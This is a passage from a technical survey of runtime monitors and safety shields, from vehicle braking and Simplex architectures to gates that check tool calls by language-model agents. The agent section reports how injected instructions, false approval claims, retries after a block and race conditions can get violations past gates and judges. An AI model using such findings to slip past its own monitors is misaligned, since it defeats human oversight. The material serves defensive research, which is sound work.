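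The usual measure of false alarms is the average number of samples before one occurs if nothing has changed, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) calls the average run length, $\gamma$. With a threshold of $\ln\gamma$, the expected detection delay is approximately

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln\gamma}{D}$$

When false alarms are rare, no other method can do substantially better. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to errors in language model output, gives an intuitive reason. Each sample after the change supplies $D$ units of evidence on average, and the monitor needs $\ln\gamma$ units before it may raise an alarm.

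If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the change shifts the average by $\Delta$, then $D = \Delta^2/2\sigma^2$. For a shift of one standard deviation and one false alarm per million samples, the delay is $13.8/0.5 \approx 28$ samples. The table gives the delay for other values.

| Shift, in standard deviations of the noise | Delay with one false alarm per 1,000 samples | Delay with one false alarm per million samples |
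|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,380 samples | 2,760 samples |
| 0.5 | 55 samples | 111 samples |
| 1 | 14 samples | 28 samples |
| 2 | 3 samples | 7 samples |

Making false alarms a thousand times rarer only doubles the delay, but halving the shift quadruples it. Reducing sensor noise therefore usually shortens the delay more than lowering the alarm threshold does.

Accumulating evidence across samples also detects a shift much faster than judging each sample alone. A monitor that raises an alarm only when a single sample is extreme would need a threshold of about 4.75 standard deviations to limit false alarms to one per million samples. After a shift of one standard deviation, it would take more than 11,000 samples on average to raise an alarm.

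The formula assumes that the designer knows $f_1$, but with unknown dynamics the designer rarely does. A common remedy is to tune the monitor to the smallest change that matters. A monitor tuned to a shift of one standard deviation still responds in about 9 samples if the true shift is two standard deviations. But if the true shift is less than half the shift it is tuned to, $\ell$ stays negative on average and the monitor may miss the change for a very long time. The formula also assumes independent samples. Reading a sensor ten times as often provides little extra information if the same vibration affects ten successive readings.

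Some monitors suppress false alarms with a fixed waiting time. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) describes a monitor for an aircraft that steers itself along a runway, using a neural network to interpret camera images. One of the monitor's rules raises an alarm when a large heading error persists for more than 10 seconds, because the controller usually corrects shorter deviations. If the aircraft rolls at 5 m/s with a heading error of 10 degrees, it drifts almost 9 m sideways in that time. Whether this is acceptable depends on the runway's width, so the designer has to include the waiting time in $T_{\text{detect}}$.

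### Braking to test the brakes

Change detection theory describes how many samples a monitor needs, but those samples must contain information about the mismatch. Samples taken while the vehicle is only rolling contain no information about its brakes, so $D = 0$ and the expected delay is infinite. The controller therefore has to test the brakes before it needs them. Such a *probing action* is useful only if the vehicle is still safe after the worst result.

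Suppose the vehicle brakes fully for half a second at 80 m from the wall. At the true rate of 4 m/s², its speed falls from 20 to 18 m/s, and it covers

$$20 \cdot 0.5 - \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 4 \cdot 0.5^2 = 9.5 \text{ m}$$

The wall is now 70.5 m away. Stopping from 18 m/s takes $18^2/(2 \cdot 4) = 40.5$ m, which leaves 30 m. If the vehicle continues at 18 m/s, the system has about 1.7 seconds to decide and respond.

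Whether the tap is long enough depends on the sensor. Suppose an accelerometer measures deceleration with a noise standard deviation of 4 m/s² per sample, equal to the difference between the expected 8 m/s² and the true 4 m/s². At 100 samples per second, the tap yields 50 samples, more than the 28 the monitor needs on average. At 10 samples per second, it yields only 5, which provide an average of 2.5 units of evidence, below the threshold of 13.8.

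The monitor needs 28 samples on average, so even 50 don't guarantee an alarm. The evidence from 50 samples exceeds the threshold with a probability of about 94%. In the other 6% of cases, a shield that takes the absence of an alarm as proof of good brakes would return to its old rule, brake only when the model requires it, and hit the wall. It is safer for the shield to plan for 4 m/s² until the samples clearly favour 8, because an inconclusive test then delays the vehicle without endangering it.

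A slow sensor can also collect enough evidence if the vehicle brakes for longer. At 10 samples per second, 28 samples take 2.8 seconds. By then the vehicle is 39.7 m from the wall, moving at 8.8 m/s, and needs less than 10 m to stop, but it has lost more than half its speed.

The test still assumes that the brakes can slow the vehicle by at least $20^2/(2 \cdot 80) = 2.5$ m/s², the rate needed to stop from 20 m/s within 80 m. If the brakes are weaker, the vehicle is already too close to stop in time when the tap begins. Testing at 200 m would lower the required rate to 1 m/s², but the brakes would have more time to change between the test and the stop. A half-second tap also can't reveal brakes that fade only after several seconds of use.

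Fulton and Platzer's algorithm, described earlier, chooses such experiments automatically when its candidate models predict different results. For discrete-event systems, Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis (1998), in *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems*, argue that engineers often design the controller and the diagnostic system separately, and that this can determine whether the diagnostic system can identify faults. They therefore propose designing the two together. For example, if the vehicle's controller drives so smoothly that it never brakes before the wall, even the best possible monitor will get no data about the brakes.

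### Keeping a simple controller in reserve

After an alarm, the system needs a trusted response. The *Simplex architecture*, the forerunner of shielding, keeps one in reserve. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi developed it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995) so that factories and defence systems could replace software while it was running.

The usual protection at the time was to run several copies of a program and follow the majority, which made upgrades difficult. Upgrading a minority of the copies had no effect because the rest outvoted them, and upgrading a majority made the whole system fail if the new version had a bug. Simplex combines two controllers. A complex one controls the system while a simple, well-tested one stands by. A decision module lets the complex controller act only while the simple one could still recover the system.

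*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight software is sophisticated and works well over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions the secondary controller can handle.

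Sha lists three requirements for this arrangement. The complex software must be unable to corrupt the simple controller, the simple controller must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the designer has allowed for. Running on time is part of the timing condition, because if the complex software can occupy the processor for one second, that second counts towards $T_{\text{respond}}$.

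### Storing the response before it is needed

A traditional Simplex design requires proof that the simple controller can recover from every state in which the complex one may act. Such proofs are difficult for systems with complicated dynamics. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, avoid them by checking one plan at a time while the system runs. Neither controller has to be correct. At each step, the system does the following:

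1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller builds a sequence that begins with this command and is meant to end in a situation that stays safe indefinitely, such as a parked car.
3. A decision module uses a model of the system to simulate the whole sequence.
4. If the sequence is safe, the module stores it and executes its first command.
5. If the sequence is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module executes the next command from the sequence it stored earlier.

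The system must start with a stored sequence that is permanently safe. As long as the module accepts only replacements that are also safe, the system stays safe whatever the two controllers propose.

The design makes $T_{\text{decide}}$ very short because the response already exists when the system needs it. If a check is slow, the system acts more cautiously but still has a plan.

Sheikhi and colleagues tested the architecture on simulated F-16 aircraft that started on a large circle and flew towards its centre at 807 feet per second, on course to collide. They adapted the backup controller's neural networks from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and compared the architecture with the same networks acting without any check. In aviation, a horizontal distance below 500 feet counts as a near collision. The decision module required 1,500 feet except where the table lists other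 settings.

| Aircraft | Smallest distance with the networks alone | Smallest distance with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 7 | 277 ft | no violation with a required distance of 1,500, 1,000 or 500 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe both alone and under Black-Box Simplex. The smaller distance under Black-Box Simplex is an advantage because the aircraft made smaller detours. With three, seven and fifteen aircraft, the networks failed on their own, but the system stayed safe under Black-Box Simplex. This is good evidence that a runtime check can turn two unreliable controllers into a safe system.

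The simulation is less informative about unknown dynamics, because the module's predictions and the aircraft's flight came from the same model, so the predictions were bound to be right. Mehmood, Bak and colleagues state in *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, a shorter description of the architecture, that the techniques for checking uncertain systems assume an accurate model. The result for 15 aircraft leaves little room for error, since two aircraft flying directly towards each other at this speed cover the spare half foot in less than a thousandth of a second. The required distance of 1,500 feet does include a margin, as it is three times the limit for a near collision, but the check doesn't determine whether that margin is large enough for a particular model's errors.

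Simulation speed could also limit the method. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. Simulating 15 aircraft one after another would therefore cover only about seven seconds of flight for each in the two seconds between decisions, so checking a long manoeuvre would require parallel computation.

The architecture can allow for limited model errors. In a second simulation, with seven robots, Sheikhi and colleagues added a small disturbance to every position and velocity at each step. The module took about 2 milliseconds to calculate all the states the robots might reach. As with any worst-case shield, the guarantee depends on the size of the assumed disturbance.

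With the assumed braking rate of 8 m/s², the module would accept the plan "roll for one more step, then brake fully" until the vehicle was about 25 m from the wall. It would then reject the next plan and execute the stored one, and the vehicle would hit the wall, as it did with an ordinary shield.

### A fallback with the same error

In that example, the fallback fails because its safety depends on the same wrong number as the main plan. The failure becomes visible when observations still disagree with the model after the fallback has taken over. For the vehicle, that is too late unless the system has already tested the fallback, as with the tap on the brakes. Decades of use can also provide independent evidence about a fallback, as they do for the Boeing 747 control laws.

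Stopping is not always a safe fallback either. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act through learned software, points out that an immediate stop can be hazardous for a robot that is balancing, carrying a load or in physical contact with someone. The designer of such a robot has to choose a different response for each task. If a test shows that stopping tips the robot over, the fallback needs a shield too.

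### Sensors in common

The monitor and the shield can also fail together if they read the same sensor. He et al. consider an insect or dirt on the camera lens, which can mislead the network that steers the aircraft. A monitor that used only that network's estimate of the aircraft's position would be misled too. Their architecture therefore lets the monitor read independent information, such as redundant sensors or the pilot's input.

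A second sensor reveals this kind of failure when its reading differs from the first. If the vehicle's rangefinder shows 60 m and a map with satellite positioning shows 50 m, the monitor can raise an alarm without determining which is right, and the shield can use the smaller distance in the meantime. With only one rangefinder, the constant error described earlier produces no such discrepancy.

Adding sensors helps less if they share a hidden weakness. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists software, communication, calibration and power supply as dependencies that redundant components may share. For example, two rangefinders calibrated against the same faulty reference will give the same wrong distance.

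### Switching back and forth

A system can also stay safe while making no progress. In Sheikhi and colleagues' robot experiments, the robots start on a circle and have to reach the opposite side. If any two paths conflict, the decision module switches all the robots to their stored plan, which sends them out of the circle. When the conflict has passed, the main controller sends them back in, and the conflict returns. In groups of 13 or more, no robot reached its target in any of the 20 simulations run for each group size.

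A designer can recognize this failure when the number of switches keeps rising but the distance to the target does not fall. A monitor that checks only for collisions would not detect it, because endless switching violates no safety property. The designer could add a deadline for the task so that the monitor also detects a lack of progress.

Switching fewer robots reduced the problem. The module switches one robot to its stored plan, checks the combined plan again, and switches another only if a conflict remains. With this method, 94% of robots in groups of 13 reached their targets, as did 59% in groups of 16.

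Noise near an alarm threshold can cause the same problem in a single machine. One remedy is to use two thresholds. For example, a monitor might raise an alarm at a heading error of 10 degrees and withdraw it only below 8. A wider gap makes the system switch less often but keeps it in its fallback mode longer after the danger has passed.

### Errors that nothing measures

Finally, a model monitor can check the model only against the quantities it measures. Suppose the vehicle's monitor checks distance, speed and deceleration. If a pedestrian steps in front of the vehicle, all three can match the model's predictions until the impact, because the model contains a wall but no pedestrians. The rest of the system gives no warning either, because the shield classifies every action as safe.

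This failure shows only as a violation or near miss with no model alarm before it. Engineers can look for such cases in the records of past runs. If a person took control and braked sharply, and neither the monitor nor the shield had reported anything unusual, then the model is missing something that matters to safety. A near miss can reveal the gap before anyone is hurt, provided that the system records events even when it raises no alarm.

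## Language-model agents that use tools

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, software trained to produce text, chooses actions and carries them out by calling *tools*. A tool is a function with arguments, such as one that sends an email or transfers money. The agent is the controller, and each tool call is an action. A *gate* is a kind of shield that checks each proposed call before the tool runs and blocks it if necessary.

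The designer of such a gate has no equations of motion and cannot predict everything a call will cause outside the program. For example, an approved email address may forward its mail to strangers. Some policies also depend on what a text means, and to enforce these the gate relies on a *judge*, usually another language model, which may misread the text. The designer also cannot be sure whether a blocked agent will give up, ask the user, or rephrase the same request.

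The shields in earlier sections work even when the controller is unknown, because they check every action. A gate does too if its checks are always correct. But if each check has some chance of missing a violation, an agent that tries again after every block will eventually get a violation through.

### Enforcing a payment cap

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, develops a theory of these gates around an assistant that handles email and payments. It has to follow three policies:

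- Never email personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- Never transfer more than a fixed amount $c$ to any one recipient in a day.
- Send nothing more after the user withdraws access.

The gate can enforce the payment cap with one counter for each recipient and day. Let $s_{k,w}$ be the amount already sent to recipient $k$ on day $w$. The gate permits a further transfer of $v$ only if

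$$s_{k,w} + v \le c$$

and then adds $v$ to the counter. If the cap is 500 dollars and Bob has already received 400 today, the gate blocks a transfer of 150 and permits one of 100. For the rule about withdrawn access, it only has to remember whether the user has withdrawn it.

Ray proves that when every check returns a correct answer, a gate can enforce a policy soundly and transparently if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate's memory can distinguish histories with a bad prefix from those without one. If both conditions hold, the gate tracks the history and blocks any call that would complete a bad prefix. Blocking is always safe in this model because it leaves the outside world unchanged.

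If the policy is not a safety property, some endless run violates it even though, after any finite number of steps, the run could still be continued in a way that complies. A transparent gate, which never interferes with compliant runs, has to permit every step of that run and so permits the violation. For example, the gate cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because the confirmation could always still come later. Unlike an edit automaton, the gate has to decide on each call immediately, and it cannot undo a payment.

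A designer may also want to know whether a set of rules can ever block anything, since a badly written rule might never apply. Ray shows that no algorithm can answer this for every rule set if the rules may use two counters that go down as well as up. An algorithm does exist for rules whose counters only grow and are each compared only with fixed limits, such as the payment cap.

Even enforcing the payment cap depends on how engineers install the gate. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) lists conditions under which a gate prevents every violation. Every effect must pass through the gate, the gate must reject every unsafe request, a failed check must block the call, and the system must handle requests one at a time. Suppose the agent proposes two 300-dollar transfers to Bob at the same time, and both checks read the counter before either transfer updates it. Each transfer alone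 is below the 500-dollar cap, so the gate permits both and Bob receives 600 dollars.

### Judging what a text means

A counter can't determine whether an email contains personal data. The judge therefore gives each email a risk score, and the gate blocks the email if the score reaches a threshold. The gate can err by missing a violation or by blocking a compliant action. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but blocks more compliant actions.

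Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard statistical result, to find the lowest rate of wrongly blocked actions that any rule can achieve at each miss rate with the available information. Adding a second judge helps only if its score provides information that the first judge's score lacks.

In one of Ray's simulations, the judge's scores are normally distributed with mean 0 for compliant actions and mean 2.5 for violations, both with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the best trade-offs for this judge, and the chance that it misses at least one violation if the agent attempts 20 and the errors are independent.

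| Violations missed | Compliant actions blocked | Chance that at least one of 20 violations gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 64% |
| 1% | 43% | 18% |
| 0.26% | 62% | 5% |

A real judge's distributions are unknown, so the designer has to set the threshold from examples. Suppose the designer has $n$ known violations and wants to miss at most a fraction $\tau$ of violations. Ray's method sorts the examples' scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position $\lfloor (n+1)\tau \rfloor$ as the threshold. With 39 examples and a target of 5%, that is the second-lowest score. With fewer than 19 examples at the same target, the position is zero and the gate has to block everything. The method keeps the average miss rate at or below the target, but only if future violations are statistically interchangeable with the examples.

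Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that read untrusted text. Of these, 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were goals that an attacker might plant in a web page or message. Depending on the judge, a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen user request with a probability of 0.66 to 0.86, counting ties as half. Larger models were not consistently better.

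The thresholds were often impractical. Ray repeatedly set the threshold on half the examples and tested it on the other half. When the target was to miss at most 5% of attacks, each half contained too few attacks, so the method blocked everything for all 23 judges. With a 10% target, a judge based on the model Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of user requests. With a 20% target, the same judge missed about 14% of attacks, but the uncertainty range extended to 26%, so the test did not confirm that it met the target.

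This test was hard for the judges because they saw only the instruction, while the correct label depended on who had written it. "Send 100 dollars to Bob" may be acceptable from the user but not from a stranger's web page. In another experiment, Ray created 123 pairs of cases with identical tool calls and text. The instruction came from the user in one case and from untrusted tool output in the other. A judge with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, gave the unauthorised case the higher score in 116 pairs. A judge with 3 billion parameters did so in 15 pairs and gave both cases the same score in the other 108.

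The 7-billion-parameter judge also did much better on a separate set of 60 labelled actions. With a target of 10%, it missed about 6% of violations and blocked 3% of compliant actions. Its performance on one kind of violation is therefore a poor guide to its performance on another, so a designer has to measure it on the policy the gate will enforce.

### How the agent responds to a block

These error rates are for single actions. Ray proves that applying the judge to logs of an agent that ran without a gate can fail to predict the gate's overall performance.

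Suppose two agents, one cooperative and one persistent, each make up to two proposals, and a judge gives every proposal the same score. Each agent's first proposal violates the policy with probability 0.1. If the gate permits the first proposal, the second always complies, so the two agents' logs look the same when there is no gate. After a block, the cooperative agent's next proposal complies, but the persistent agent's violates the policy half the time.

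A gate that must never permit a violation has to block the first proposal, because the score doesn't indicate whether that proposal is safe. The gate can permit the cooperative agent's next proposal but has to block the persistent agent's. On average, it blocks 0.9 compliant proposals from the cooperative agent and $0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4$ from the persistent one. The designer can't predict which figure applies without observing how the agent responds to a block, because the other available evidence is the same for both agents, as it was for the weak and strong bridges.

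The gate can use its record of past blocks to make better decisions. In another of Ray's examples, a retry is a violation with probability 0.6 if the blocked proposal had a high score, but only 0.02 if it had a low score. The retry gets the same score either way. If the total risk of a violation is capped at 5%, a gate that uses the earlier score wrongly blocks an average of 0.55 proposals per run, compared with 0.86 for the best gate that uses only the current score and the step number.

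Ray also ran a real agent, based on a 7-billion-parameter model, with and without gates. The agent worked on banking, Slack, travel and office tasks from AgentDojo while reading text that contained planted instructions. Each condition had 949 runs.

| Gate | Tool calls blocked | Runs with a successful attack | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
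| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The gate with the smaller judge prevented most attacks, but only by blocking most of the agent's work. In the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet this gate blocked 85% of calls and reduced task completion from 26% to 16%. Across all the tasks, the gate with the larger judge had no statistically significant effect. The two gates used different thresholds, so the comparison does not show that smaller judges are safer.

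To find out whether blocking can cause attacks, Ray reran 389 combinations of task and attack and compared the results for each with and without the gate. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the larger judge, 29 succeeded only without the gate and 22 only with it. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking had diverted the agent into a different attack.

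That explanation is plausible but unproven. On the same tasks, 45 attacks on the ungated agent succeeded in the original experiment and 38 in the rerun, so the results varied even without a gate. This variation could account for some of the attacks that succeeded only with a gate. Running each condition several times would help separate the two causes.

An agent's response to a blocked call may also depend on the feedback it receives. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that checks tool calls against a policy written in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. When the gate blocks a call, it returns the violated rule and a hint. In tests with five language models, agents without the gate executed at least 33 forbidden calls, while agents with the gate executed none. With the feedback, task success did not change significantly. *MENTOR* (2026) describes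 a gate that also suggests a permitted tool call, but it relies on a language model to interpret the task and the tools' output.

Blocking can even help an agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a case where forbidden calls silently corrupted the records the agent was working on. The gate stopped these calls, which improved both safety and task success. A gate's effect on useful work therefore depends on the agent, the feedback and the task, so designers have to measure it with the gate running.

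### Monitoring the judge and the effects of a call

The gate for the personal-data rule relies on a claim about the judge's error rate, and that rate may change after the designer sets the threshold. In Ray's tests, adding a false statement that an administrator had approved the action raised the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. The payment cap was unaffected because its check doesn't read such text.

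A monitor therefore has to test the judge during operation, but checking a sample of permitted emails would be inefficient. Suppose 1 email in 1,000 violates the rule and the judge misses 1 in 10 of these violations. About 1 email in 10,000 is a missed violation, so a person who reads 1,000 permitted emails has a 90% chance of finding none. If the judge's miss rate doubled, that chance would still be 82%.

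Engineers can instead give the judge 100 emails known to violate the rule, without sending any of them. If the miss rate doubled from 10% to 20%, the expected number of misses would rise from 10 to 20. This test is much more sensitive, but it covers only the kinds of violation the engineers thought to include.

The monitor also has to observe what happens after a call. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that checks conditions on the inputs before each call and conditions on the result afterwards. The first check acts as a shield, and the second acts as a model monitor because it compares the tool's actual result with the specified result. For example, if a mail tool should deliver to one address but reports delivery to 40, the monitor can raise an alarm and the shield can block further emails, but neither can recall the email already sent.

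The payment cap may also need this kind of check. The gate limits the amounts the agent requests, but if a faulty payment service executes each request twice, the recipient can receive up to twice the cap. As with the vehicle's shield, the guarantee covers commands, not their effects. The gate is enough on its own if the policy concerns requested transfers, or if the designer can trust the payment service to execute each request exactly once.

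Information can also become outdated between a check and the action that relies on it. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) describes an agent that helps someone renew a passport. The agent checks a draft and records that it is ready, and then the user edits a required field. The draft is still recorded as ready, but the agent checked only the earlier version.

Alglave and Cousot prove that a sound gate may permit an action only if it is acceptable in every world that fits the gate's observations. If the gate has only the old result, those worlds include one in which the edit introduced an error, so the gate has to block the submission or run a new check. The gate can avoid blocking acceptable actions only if its observations distinguish every world where the action is acceptable from those where it isn't.

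### Rules and predictions of risk

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a rule language for agents. Each rule consists of a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. In one of the paper's examples, a rule applies before any money transfer, and the system asks the user to confirm if the recipient is not a verified family member. Other possible responses are to stop the agent, execute a predefined action, or ask the language model to reconsider.

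Wang and colleagues tested the rules on agents in three settings. For agents that write and run code, the rules intercepted over 90% of risky programs. For simulated household robots, the rules reduced the share of hazardous instructions carried out from as high as 79% to zero in all ten categories, but they also reduced the share of safe tasks completed from 59% to 54%. In a driving simulator, the car obeyed the traffic rules in all eight scenarios.

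The researchers wrote the code agent's rules from descriptions of the same types of risk that the test contained. The results therefore show that the language can express useful rules, but they give little evidence of how the rules would handle risks that their author did not foresee. When a language model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87% of the risky code and about 71% of the household hazards, and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios.

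A fixed rule can also respond too late. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Leaving to collect a parcel doesn't break the rule, but the robot may not return in time. *ProbGuard* is a monitor that estimates this risk from recorded runs. It reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, and counts how often one situation follows another. From these counts it builds a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of each next situation.

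The recorded runs may not include every possible transition, so the method adds one to the count of each. If a situation occurred 20 times and has four possible successors, a successor that never followed it gets a probability of $(0+1)/(20+4) \approx 4\%$. During operation, the monitor uses the chain to calculate the probability that the run will stay safe, and intervenes if it falls below a threshold.

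In seven scenarios with a simulated car, the monitor warned before every violation. At a threshold that caused no false alarms, warnings came up to 15.84 seconds ahead, but only 0.01 seconds ahead in one red-light scenario. A stricter threshold increased that scenario's warning time to about 15 seconds. The researchers learned each driving model from 30 recorded runs, far fewer than their formal accuracy guarantee requires. They also used plain frequencies for the car, without the imaginary observations, because the guarantee would otherwise have needed too much data.

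For agents that run on language models, the usual intervention is a warning added to the agent's instructions, which the agent can ignore. In the household tests, these warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent completed 80% as many tasks as it did without the monitor. The strictest setting, which stopped the agent, reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with warnings.

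The learned model does not change during operation, although the warnings are meant to change the agent's behaviour. The recorded runs may overstate the remaining risk if the agent switches off the stove after a warning, or understate it if the agent finds another unsafe way to finish the task. Ray's result about ungated logs applies here too, so the designer would need new recordings with the warnings active.

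*Think Before You Act* (2026) combines the two approaches in one gate. A model estimates the probability that an action complies with the policy, and ordinary code checks facts about the state of the tools. If either check fails, the agent receives feedback and can revise its proposed action. The designer can therefore use exact checks for facts such as an account balance and reserve the model, which can make mistakes, for questions of meaning.

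### Combining monitors of different kinds

Ferrando presents AgenticRV, a system that lets engineers combine monitors and replace one without rewriting the agent. Each monitor receives only the information it needs and can use its own method. The system translates each monitor's output into a standard verdict, such as "permit" or "reject", and a decision component uses these verdicts to control the tool call.

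In the main experiment, an agent responds to computer incidents. Before a repair, it needs a recent approval and an even more recent backup. Any report it sends must go to an approved destination and contain no secrets. One monitor checks the order and timing of events, and another checks the report's contents and destination. Ferrando ran 34 tool requests under each of four configurations.

| Active monitors | Unsafe requests executed, out of 6 | Safe requests blocked, out of 28 |
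|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Timing monitor only | 2 | 0 |
| Report monitor only | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The timing monitor did not receive the report's destination, and the report monitor had no record of approvals, so each missed violations that the other detected. Ferrando chose the requests in advance rather than generating them with a language model. The experiment shows that the monitors work together as designed, but it doesn't measure how they would perform with an agent that changes its plans after a block. In a further demonstration, a language model chose the actions, but there was only one run for each of four scenarios.

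The system also separates attempted actions from completed ones. Suppose the agent tries to send a report that contains a secret and the gate blocks it. A monitor that treats every attempt as a permanent violation would reject all later reports, including harmless ones. Resetting the monitor would avoid this but also erase the approvals. Ferrando's timing monitor keeps the history and checks only whether the current request is permitted, so a harmless report can go through after a blocked one.

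Removing too much information from a monitor's input can lead the system to allow unsafe actions or block safe ones. In another test, the agent needed approval for the specific incident it was reporting. When Ferrando removed the incident's identifier from the timing monitor's input, the system accepted an approval for one incident as permission to report another, and one of six unsafe reports went out. When the monitor received the reporting requests but not the approvals, it blocked both safe reports.

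Ferrando proves that engineers can replace a monitor without changing the system's decisions if the new monitor produces the same common verdicts and control information, including any timeouts. A more accurate judge may therefore be a poor replacement if it responds too slowly. If the system permits calls when a check times out, the slower judge could let through a violation that the old monitor would have blocked.
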